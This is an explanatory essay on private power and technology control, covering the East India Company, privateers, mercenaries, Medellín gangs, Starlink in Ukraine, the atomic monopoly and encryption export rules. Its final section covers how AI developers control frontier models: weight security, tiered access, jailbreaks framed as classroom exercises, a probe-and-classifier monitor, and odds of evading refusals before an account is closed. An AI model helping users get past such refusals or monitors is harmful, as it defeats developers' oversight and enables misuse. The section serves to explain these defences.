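Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and Charles II's charter of 1661 allowed it to make war on non-Christian rulers. In 1764 its troops defeated the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II and his allies at Buxar. The next year he granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. He had little choice, but the grant was still useful because it let the company collect an existing tax in his name. By the early nineteenth century the company had roughly 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

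Parliament took control of the company in stages. In 1773 it lent the company money to save it from bankruptcy, and created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta. In 1784 it put a board of up to six privy counsellors over the company's civil and military government. It ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833, leaving the former trading company to govern India on Britain's behalf.

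The directors never used their army to resist. In 1858 they could hardly have done so, because much of the Bengal army had mutinied the year before and British government troops had helped to defeat it. The law of 1784 is a better test of whether norms restrained them. The company's army was intact then, and Britain had just lost a war in America, yet the directors accepted the new board. They and their British officers probably took it for granted that Parliament outranked them. But the directors also lived in London, where Parliament could seize their property, and they needed Parliament to renew their trading monopoly, so self-interest alone might explain why they complied.

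The mutiny of 1857 shows that the company needed the cooperation of its Indian soldiers. Soldiers at Meerut rebelled after a rumour that their new cartridges contained cow and pig fat, which offended Hindus and Muslims. They went to Delhi and asked the Mughal emperor Bahadur Shah, who was 81 and had no real army, to lead them. Like the infant Henry VI, he was useful because people already knew his title. The company's Madras and Bombay armies mostly stayed loyal.

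Restraint on the East India Company was weaker. A famine that began in Bengal in 1769 may have killed several million people, while the company went on collecting taxes. Bengalis could see the abuse but had no way to punish it. That power lay with Parliament, which was about six months away by ship and had some members who owned company stock. Parliament later impeached Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, for misconduct, and acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial.

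### Privateers

A privateer was a private ship with a government licence to capture enemy merchant vessels in wartime. The captain brought each captured ship before a prize court, which decided whether he had taken it lawfully. If the court ruled for him, he could sell the ship and cargo. If he captured a neutral ship, he might have to give it back, and without a licence he risked hanging as a pirate. Two crews with the same guns who did the same things could be treated differently because only one had a licence.

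Seven European powers declared privateering abolished in 1856, and more than 40 other states later joined them. Their interests explain much of this support. Britain had the largest navy and the most merchant ships to lose, so it gained from a rule that only navies could fight at sea. The United States had a small navy and had relied on about 500 privateers in the War of 1812, so it refused to sign.

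The American Civil War tested whether the ban could restrain a government that had never accepted it. The Confederacy licensed privateers in 1861. The Union threatened to hang their crews as pirates, but backed down when the Confederacy threatened to execute prisoners in return. Britain and France did more to hurt privateering by refusing to let either side sell captured ships in their ports. The privateers still had their guns and licences, but they had few places to sell the ships they captured, and most soon gave up. The closed ports were probably only part of the reason, because the Union blockade was also making it harder to bring captured ships home.

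### Why did states stop hiring mercenaries?

Foreign soldiers were common in eighteenth-century armies. Britain hired about 30,000 Germans to fight in the American War of Independence. By the late nineteenth century, European states had largely stopped raising armies this way.

The political scientist Janice Thomson explained this mainly by states' interests in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994). A government that wanted to stay neutral had to stop its people from joining other countries' wars, or it might be blamed for what they did. In 1793 a French envoy recruited Americans to attack British shipping, and Congress banned such enlistment the following year. Other countries passed similar laws, which left rulers with fewer foreigners to hire.

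Sarah Percy argued in *Mercenaries* (2007) that interests alone didn't explain why states avoided hiring mercenaries. People had disapproved of them for centuries because mercenaries fought for money instead of a cause and might answer to no legitimate authority. She thought this moral norm had discouraged states from hiring them even when they would have been useful.

Both theories can explain why foreigners still serve in the French Foreign Legion and Britain's Gurkha regiments, since a state commands these soldiers. A better test comes from Papua New Guinea, whose government agreed in 1997 to pay a British company, Sandline International, $36 million to help defeat separatists on the island of Bougainville. The commander of the country's army, Jerry Singirok, denounced the deal on the radio and had the mercenaries arrested. Crowds supported him, and the prime minister stepped aside. Arbitrators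 later upheld the contract and ruled that the country still owed Sandline the rest of its fee, but the contract's legal validity had not protected the operation from opposition at home.

This fits Percy's theory better, because the government wanted the mercenaries and neutrality was not at stake. But Singirok's soldiers were short of money and may have objected mainly to the price. The norm did not stop Sierra Leone from hiring the South African company Executive Outcomes in 1995, and a few hundred of the company's men helped drive back a rebel army.

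### What the Montreux Document binds

Modern military companies guard convoys, maintain weapons and train soldiers, among other jobs. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) led an effort to clarify the law on them. Seventeen governments, including those of the United States, China and Iraq, approved the resulting document in September 2008. The ICRC published the full text in *The Montreux Document* (2009).

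The Montreux Document is not legally binding, but its first part restates duties that states and companies already have. A government that hires a company keeps its own obligations, and it may not hand over certain jobs, such as command of a prisoner-of-war camp. It is responsible for the company's crimes if, for example, it gave the instructions or actually controlled what the staff did, but not merely because it signed a contract. The staff must obey the laws of war and the criminal law of the country they work in. The ICRC's *Montreux Document in a nutshell* explains that these rules bind states because they come from treaties and long-standing custom.

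The second part recommends good practices, such as checking a company's record before hiring it, but governments don't have to follow them. Companies can't formally join the document, although a separate code of conduct binds those that sign it. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document* counts 59 participating states. The text takes no position on whether governments should use such companies at all, so it is evidence of a restraint norm but not an abstention norm.

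A clear rule is of limited use to people who can't enforce it. In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square. The occupation authorities had given foreign contractors immunity from Iraqi law, so Iraq could not try them. An American jury convicted four guards in 2014, but President Trump pardoned them in 2020. The Russian government easily ignored its own ban on mercenary work, paying Wagner for years before the company's mutiny.

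### Gangs in Medellín

Unlike companies and privateers, which had some form of legal permission, the street gangs of Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, have none. In *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) counted about 350 of these gangs, known as combos, in almost every low- and middle-income neighbourhood. Most have 15 to 40 paid members and make most of their money by selling drugs. Many also break up fights, punish thieves and collect debts for weekly fees. Medellín has a professional bureaucracy and about as many police per head as Los Angeles, so the state is not weak there in the way it was in eastern Congo.

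In 2019 the researchers surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. Respondents rated how often the state and the gangs responded to common problems, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The state scored 0.41 and the gangs 0.34, but in 31 per cent of neighbourhoods the gang scored higher. When residents rated how much they trusted each side and how fair and satisfactory they found it, the state scored 0.58 and the gangs 0.43, though only 46 per cent agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without its gang. Among businesses, 89 per cent disapproved of the gangs' fees, but just 27 per cent called them too high, while 54 per cent said the city's taxes were too high.

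Residents may accept the gang partly because they overestimate how much their neighbours trust it, like officers who don't know that their colleagues also hate the ruler. They rated their own trust in the gang at 0.36 but their neighbours' trust at 0.47, while both figures for the state were 0.57. Residents may also have understated their own trust because they were embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they trusted criminals. Fear matters too, since about half of respondents expected threats or violence against anyone who refused to pay.

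Gang leaders told the researchers that they governed in order to protect their drug trade. If the streets were quiet, the police had less reason to come, and contented residents wouldn't inform on them. In simplified form, the researchers' model has a gang govern more when the state moves closer if:

λπ > γ

Here *π* is the profit the gang has to protect, and *λ* is how much more its policing helps protect that profit as the state gets closer. *γ* is how readily residents replace the gang's services with the state's. If *λ* is 0.1 and *γ* is 0.5, a gang with a profit of 2 cuts back its services when the state arrives, while one with a profit of 10 expands them.

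A change to Medellín's map in 1987 made it possible to test this. The city went from 6 districts to 16, and each new district had its own police and offices for settling disputes. Neighbouring blocks that had shared a police station could now belong to different ones, and one block might be 400 metres further from its station than the other. Residents could still use the same schools and clinics. Three decades later, researchers compared hundreds of pairs of blocks on either side of the new borders. The table gives the effect of being 400 metres closer to the state. The *p*-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if distance had no effect.

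| What people reported | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| State governance | +11% | 0.19 |
| Gang governance | +24% | 0.03 |
| Ease and speed of reaching the state | +12% | 0.05 |
| Ease and speed of reaching the gang | +18% | 0.02 |
| Legitimacy of the state | +1% | 0.88 |
| Legitimacy of the gang | +5% | 0.75 |

The gangs governed more where the state was closer, especially in places suited to selling drugs. In an earlier version of the paper, Blattman and colleagues also reported an experiment in which the city increased its services in selected neighbourhoods for two years, but this did not reduce gang rule. The study covered eighty neighbourhood units, according to J-PAL's *Contesting Criminal Gang Governance in Medellin*.

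But the border comparison doesn't show that governing more made the gangs more legitimate on average. Gangs that governed more did tend to have higher legitimacy across neighbourhoods, with a correlation of 0.55. Near likely drug markets, the border comparison shows that the legitimacy of both the gang and the state fell. Residents there may have disliked the drug trade more than they valued the order the gangs provided.

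The researchers had no data on where gangs operated before 1987, so they had to assume that the city had not drawn its borders around gang territory. They were also usually comparing two blocks under the same gang, so the comparison can show whether a gang's extra effort on one block won it more acceptance there, but not how much acceptance the gang would lose if it stopped governing altogether.

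### Starlink in Ukraine

Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite internet network. Ukraine's army depends on Starlink to fly drones and aim artillery, although it isn't a weapon. SpaceX can switch the service off remotely, much as an AI developer can withdraw a customer's access.

In late September 2022, Musk told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to recapture, according to three people who spoke to Reuters for an investigation reprinted in the Daily Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). They said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and they thought Musk feared a Russian nuclear response. A Ukrainian military official blamed the blackout for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops, although Ukraine later retook the area. SpaceX called the report inaccurate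 without saying what was wrong with it.

Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson told a different, better-known story about Crimea, writing that Musk had switched off Starlink coverage there to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to switch off and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

Governments responded by seeking firmer commitments or alternatives. The Pentagon signed a contract in 2023 to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, and the European Union is developing its own satellite network. Ukraine, which could not easily replace Starlink, kept working with SpaceX. In February 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX introduced a list of approved terminals, which cut off the ones Russian troops were using despite American sanctions. Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) reported in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry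 says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine have been ‘cut off’* that some Ukrainian units also lost their connection. A Ukrainian adviser called the result a catastrophe for Russia, but several commanders quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* said that Russian assaults had continued.

By October 2026 it was unclear whether Washington had taken over Musk's role. On 14 October, terminals for Starshield, the military version of Starlink, stopped working on fast-moving Ukrainian drones. Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to limit the service had come from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield. Trump, who had been pressing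 Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries, said that he was not responsible and that he didn't think Musk was either. But a senior Ukrainian official said in UNN's *The order to restrict Starlink for Ukraine did indeed come from the White House* (2026) that American officials had told Kyiv it was a White House decision.

Reports also conflict on whether the restriction has ended. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) cited Ukrainian reports that service had fully resumed on 15 October, but a Ukrainian defence official said that day that terminals worked only at speeds up to 160 kilometres per hour. The next day, the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said that Kyiv was still negotiating over the speed limit. He said "we can only guess" who would decide, according to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone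 defense*.

His remark shows that most of what the norm account relies on is missing here. If Ukrainians don't know who made a decision, they can't easily agree that someone has overstepped. In 2022 Musk needed his engineers' cooperation, but they had no public rule to appeal to. The order shocked some employees, but staff carried it out. The US government has more influence because it has about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX, but it also needs the company. When Trump threatened those contracts in 2025, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, though he soon took this back.

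### Do private holders borrow their standing from the state?

Weber's view that private force needs the state's permission fits privateers well, since they became pirates if they lost their licences. It also fits the East India Company in Britain, although in India the company used the Mughal emperor's authority too.

Medellín's gangs are evidence against a strict version of the claim. They have won some trust from residents while the state treats them as criminals. In eastern Congo, households likewise regarded most militias formed by villagers as legitimate. But the Medellín survey measured trust, perceived fairness and satisfaction. A resident can think a gang is fair without believing it has a right to rule, so the survey is clearer evidence of acceptance than of legitimacy in Weber's sense.

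A state's permission may matter most among strangers. A gang's territory is often only a few blocks, where everyone knows its members and what happens to people who defy them. A privateer could sail into a port where nobody had heard of him, show his licence and sell a captured ship. Local acceptance can support a small private power without the state, but none of these cases shows it supporting a large one.

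### Entitlement, restraint and abstention

Norms about who is entitled to a power can support private holders when a government publicly grants the right and can transfer it to someone else. Parliament did both with the East India Company. Such norms protect the holder from rivals but not from the government that granted the right. No comparable rule covers Starlink's use in Ukraine's war, and its position depends much more on the lack of a good substitute.

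Norms of restraint have a worse record, because the people who suffer an abuse often cannot punish it. This was true of Bengalis under the East India Company and of Iraqis after Nisour Square. Medellín's gangs do limit their fees and keep order, but largely to avoid attracting the police. Blattman and colleagues point to El Salvador, where gangs had almost no retail drug trade to protect and provided little order in return for the money they extorted.

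Abstention norms can work even against profitable private violence, as the end of privateering shows. Privateers needed licences and ports, so a fairly small number of governments could stop them by withholding both. Mercenaries are harder to suppress because a desperate government can hire them quietly and call them advisers. There is no norm against building satellite networks, and Europe has responded to Musk's power by building another one. The best-known abstention norm is the one against nuclear weapons, but governments also restrict the materials a newcomer would need to build them.

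## When does controlling a technology keep it exclusive?

A technology stays exclusive longest when it depends on something scarce that is hard to make in secret. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons now. Knowledge that people can copy is much harder to keep exclusive, as American officials found in the 1990s when they tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad.

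### The American atomic monopoly

When the United States bombed Hiroshima, it revealed its most valuable secret, that an atomic bomb would work. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that governments had hesitated to pay for a project that might produce nothing. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima.

Efforts to keep nuclear research secret sometimes revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American scientists had almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to warn Stalin. In August 1945 the US government published a report on its atomic bomb project that accidentally mentioned reactor poisoning, which can shut a reactor down. Officials cut the sentence from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion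 that the problem was important.

The Americans also tried to buy up the raw materials. They and the British set up the Combined Development Trust in 1944 to acquire rights to uranium and thorium ores. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, received tens of millions of dollars for this in his personal bank account so that Congress wouldn't find out.

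In a secret letter to the Secretary of War that December, Groves (1945) estimated that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of current uranium output and about 65 per cent of the world's thorium. But he thought they could never control all of it. They had only 35 per cent of the large low-grade deposits that might be worked in ten years' time regardless of cost, and the Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest. Groves thought the Soviet deposits would probably be useless "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

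Stalin did disregard them. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian says that Soviet leaders didn't know in August 1945 where they would get their uranium. They found large deposits in East Germany the next year. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

Groves kept changing his estimate of how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* lists three estimates from late 1945: 7 to 10 years with normal peacetime effort, then 5 to 20 years, then 15 to 20. American industrialists had encouraged his pessimism about Soviet factories. One DuPont official told him that Soviet mechanics had let the machinery in a Moscow ammonia plant "pound itself to death" (Houghton, *(W)Archives*, 2014). In 1948 Groves told magazine readers that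 the Soviet Union would need at least a decade even if it had the complete American blueprints, but it tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

Gordin argues that Groves identified the right obstacles. The shortage of ore and the ruined economy slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But Groves assumed that a poor country would not put a bomb ahead of almost everything else its people needed, and Stalin could force the Soviet Union to do that.

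American intelligence analysts had evidence that the Soviet ore shortage was easing, but they explained it away. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes a source at an East German chemical plant who reported in January 1947 that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was making uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons a month. The analysts thought the Soviet Union lacked the ore for a programme that large, so they concluded that the programme must be going badly. Five days before the Soviet test, they still gave 1953 as the most likely date.

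### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet bomb was almost a copy of the one the Americans had tested in New Mexico in 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb.

The US Department of Energy history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI) estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union at least 12 to 18 months in building an atomic bomb. Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years. In 1950, Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs alone had saved it one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past).

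We can't test how much time spying saved the Soviet project, and the later estimates draw on some of the same historians. The estimates may also be too high, because if the project was waiting for uranium, having a design a year earlier wouldn't have produced a bomb a year earlier. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly said that 100 tons of uranium oxide captured in Germany had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which would be about as much time as several years of spying saved.

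### Why fissile material is a bottleneck

A bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that works in a bomb. The ten tonnes of natural uranium that went into an American uranium bomb contained about 70 kilograms of uranium-235. The two kinds are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass. Ord puts the cost of enrichment at about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, compared with 8 per cent for all its scientific work.

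The alternative is plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium fairly easily, but they need a reactor to make it and a heavily shielded plant to handle the radioactive spent fuel.

Ordinary reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than its low share of uranium-235 suggests. The table uses the standard formula for enrichment work and assumes waste with 0.3 per cent uranium-235, whatever the starting material. The last column is for a plant that could turn natural uranium into one bomb's worth of 90 per cent uranium in a year.

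| Starting material | Share of uranium-235 | Work already done | Time left to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | 0% | 1 year |
| Typical power-reactor fuel | 4% | 66% | 4 months |
| Fuel for some research reactors | 20% | 90% | 5 weeks |
| Iran's most enriched stock in 2025 | 60% | 98% | 1 week |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early because the plant has to process a huge amount of uranium-238 at the start. Inspectors therefore have to watch civilian fuel plants as well as weapons factories.

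The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors measure nuclear material, compare it with the plant's records, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or eight kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors can't stop a government from taking the material, but they try to warn other governments early enough for them to act. That is much harder if the government needs only a week to build a bomb.

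Suppliers can control a technology by restricting sales of the equipment it requires. In 1974 India tested a nuclear bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to restrict sales of items such as centrifuge parts and special steels. These controls work best when only a few companies make a part, because each refusal then delays the buyer by months or years.

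Controls on nuclear technology have never fully stopped its spread. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Centrifuges have also made uranium easier to enrich. Ord notes that they are about 50 times as efficient as the methods the Manhattan Project used, and that small teams perfected them soon after the war with fairly minor innovations. A modern plant needs much less space and electricity, so a government can hide it more easily.

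In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the need for enriched uranium made nuclear controls "at least somewhat enforceable", and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They also stress that enforcing nuclear controls has involved decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Afterwards the IAEA could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

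### Keeping private companies out

The United States also used the law to keep nuclear weapons out of private hands. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new government body, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all fissile material in the country. Only the commission could own a plant capable of producing enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Universities and companies could have smaller research facilities, but they didn't own the material they made there. Anyone who passed on nuclear secrets intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

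DuPont's case shows why the law mattered within the United States. The company had built and run the Hanford reactors that made plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, so secrecy couldn't keep it from learning how. After 1946 the law barred it from producing plutonium for itself. But DuPont had taken a profit of only one dollar and was keen to leave the business, so the ban faced little resistance from the company.

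The law had far less effect abroad. It stopped the exchange of information about industrial uses of atomic energy with all other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, but Britain still tested its own bomb in 1952.

Congress let companies build and run nuclear power stations from 1954, but only the government could own the fuel until 1964. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, said that compulsory government ownership no longer suited a growing civilian industry. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) left the Atomic Energy Commission's power to regulate the material intact, so the government could still decide who had it and for what purpose, much as Weber's state can license private guards without giving up its monopoly on force. Nuclear weapons have since become a common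 analogy in arguments about state control of AI, including the one between Anthropic and the Department of Defense.

### Why do only nine countries have the bomb?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

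Technical denial explains only part of this. In *Almost Nuclear* (2015), Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach counted about 30 countries that had built plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Some of these plants were only laboratories, but Japan and Germany could build a bomb if they decided to. Lack of technology better explains the case of Libya, which bought centrifuge parts from Khan but never assembled a working plant.

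A second explanation is that powerful countries have protected or threatened potential nuclear states. Francis Gavin argued in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that the United States worked hard to keep the bomb from its allies as well as its enemies. It offered allies military protection and conventional weapons, but also used sanctions, sabotage and threats to withdraw that protection.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explained in *Nuclear Politics* (2017) why this might work. A state needs a security reason to want the bomb, and it must be able to finish building it before an enemy attacks. In a simplified version of their argument, a state builds the bomb if:

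v > c and w > h

Here *v* is what the bomb would add to the state's security, and *c* is the cost of building it. The enemy would lose *w* by fighting a war to stop the programme and *h* by letting the state succeed.

Suppose *v* is 10, *c* is 4 and *h* is 8. If the enemy would lose only 3 in a war, it will attack, so the state has good reason not to try to get the bomb. If the enemy would lose 15, the state can go ahead. The Soviet Union was in roughly this position in the late 1940s, because the United States had few bombs and the Red Army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. Now suppose a dependable ally already deters the enemy, so the bomb would add only 2 to the state's security. That is less than *c*, so the bomb is no longer worth building, even though nobody would attack.

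France fits this theory too, since it had American protection but doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend it. North Korea is poor and isolated, but it could bombard Seoul if anyone attacked its nuclear plants.

The third explanation is an abstention norm against acquiring the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty combines this with an entitlement norm, because it recognises five nuclear-weapon states and calls for all other states to abstain. Maria Rost Rublee argued in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) that the treaty helped turn the bomb from a mark of a modern great power into something a respectable country did without. Some leaders came to believe this, while others went along because they cared what foreign governments thought.

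### Evidence that separates the explanations

South Korea is a fairly good test because American protection weakened while the norm did not. The United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers from the country in 1970 and 1971, as the treaty was coming into force. President Park Chung-hee then started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a plutonium-separation plant from France. When American officials found out, they warned that the alliance and economic aid were at risk, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. The start of the programme and the cancellation both followed changes in American policy, as Gavin's and Debs and Monteiro's theories would predict.

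In recent opinion polls, about 70 per cent or more of South Koreans have said they want nuclear weapons, yet their government still has not acquired them. This is also evidence against the idea that a widely shared norm restrains the country.

Sweden is better evidence for norms. It had uranium, capable engineers and a weapons programme, and it belonged to no alliance. Many politicians and officers wanted a bomb in the 1950s, but public opinion turned against the idea and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Sweden also had other reasons not to build a bomb. Its planners privately expected Western help if the Soviet Union attacked, and a bomb would have taken money from the rest of the armed forces.

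Japan can't settle the argument. It has American protection and strong public opposition to nuclear weapons, and either might be enough without the other.

Sanctions look less effective than they are if we count only the cases where a government imposed them. Nicholas Miller pointed out in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that a state dependent on American trade and aid may never start a nuclear weapons programme, because it expects to lose both if it does. The states that do start one, and are then sanctioned, mostly have less trade and aid to lose.

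The evidence is therefore clearest for protection and pressure, but the norm may make pressure easier to apply. Governments disagree about which countries are dangerous. A treaty gives them a public rule, and IAEA inspectors can report when a country breaks it, just as Weingast's officers can treat a president's third term as the signal to resist. Pressure can still fail even with a treaty. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and has not disarmed despite years of sanctions.

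### The taboo on using the bomb

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald attributed this partly to a moral taboo. American leaders considered nuclear strikes during the Korean and Vietnam wars, when neither North Korea nor North Vietnam had a bomb to retaliate with. Tannenwald found that they held back partly because they, or the people whose support they needed, thought such weapons were unacceptable. The leaders also worried about how the Soviet Union and China would react, which may also explain their restraint.

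This taboo is a restraint norm because it concerns how states use the bomb, not whether they have it. India and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons and have fought each other since without using them. Eighty years without a nuclear attack therefore does little to explain why so few countries have the bomb.

The public may be less committed to the taboo than leaders are. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would kill 100,000 civilians but save about 20,000 American soldiers. More than half approved of the strike.

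### Why encryption controls failed

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. Each extra bit doubles the number, so finding a 56-bit key by trying every value takes about 65,000 times as long as finding a 40-bit one. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 ordinary computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by the Netscape web browser. It took eight days. Americans could use a version with 128-bit keys, which nobody could break this way.

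The rules couldn't keep the stronger version in the United States. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released the free encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon reached other countries through the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. In 1995 a university press published the program's code as a book, which was legal to export and which anyone abroad could scan back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

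The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, only partly because of copying. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1999 that computer code could be protected speech, and American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. The controls couldn't keep strong encryption exclusive, but they did delay its use, since many people abroad used weak encryption because it came with their browser.

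### What makes gatekeeping last

Nuclear weapons and encryption differ in four features that affect how long gatekeeping can last.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | An ordinary computer |
| Visible production | Reactors and enrichment plants, some of them hidden | Almost nothing to see |
| Few suppliers | A limited number of specialised firms | Programmers in dozens of countries |
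| Costly copying | Each bomb needs more fissile material | Each copy is nearly free |

Copying matters most when many people know the secret. Dean thought that about 150 people in the United States would know how to make an atomic bomb. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the secret in any year, the chance that all of them would keep it for four years would be 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. One leak can be enough, because the recipient can copy what he gets. A thief who steals a kilogram of highly enriched uranium can't copy it, so he still needs at least 20 more kilograms, and each further theft is another chance to catch him.

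A scarce input helps keep a technology exclusive only if the gatekeeper can control most of the supply. The Combined Development Trust failed to control the supply of uranium ore because the ore turned out to be common. Enrichment plants have been a better place to apply controls, since ore can't be used in a bomb until someone has enriched it or made plutonium from it.

Visible production gives other governments time to respond, and fewer governments have to agree on controls when there are few suppliers. Neither helps if those governments don't want to act. The United States knew a good deal about Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s but kept sending aid because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

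## How do private developers keep control of frontier AI models?

A frontier model's weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, so most leading developers let customers use a model without giving them a copy. This gives developers close control over who uses their models and for what. It doesn't stop rivals from building similar models, and developers' control would be much weaker without courts, police and a few key suppliers.

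### From the server to the user

Developers keep a frontier model's weights on their own servers or those of a cloud company such as Amazon, so a criminal who wants the model to help him break into a hospital's computers can't run it himself. The weights could still be stolen, since a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, fit on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. Developers therefore limit which employees can reach the weights, and some also limit how fast data can leave their network. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need almost 12 days to copy a terabyte, which gives security staff time to notice. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND counted about 38 distinct ways to steal weights, so no single barrier is enough.

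The criminal instead has to send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets his software send them automatically. He sees the model's answers but not its weights.

A developer can check who a user is before giving access to a model. Opening an ordinary account is easy, but the developer may ask for more evidence of identity and purpose before it offers riskier capabilities. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* reports that OpenAI divided access to its GPT-5.5 model into tiers. Verified defenders could use it for work such as analysing malicious software. A more permissive version, for people whose job is to test systems by attacking them, required stronger verification.

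Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. Users try to get round this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping, for example by presenting a real attack as a classroom exercise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

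Monitoring can catch some harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model describes a two-stage check. A program called a probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags conversations that seem to concern cybersecurity. A separate AI model then examines these and helps decide whether to block them. If a criminal keeps trying to misuse the model, the developer can close his account.

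A simple calculation shows why developers combine these measures. Suppose each of the criminal's attempts has an 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals, and nothing else stands in his way. He has about a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Now suppose the developer has a 50 per cent chance of noticing each failed attempt and closing his account. If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* is the chance that the developer notices a failure, his chance of succeeding before he loses the account is:

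s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − d)) = 0.085 / (1 − 0.915 × 0.5) = 16 per cent

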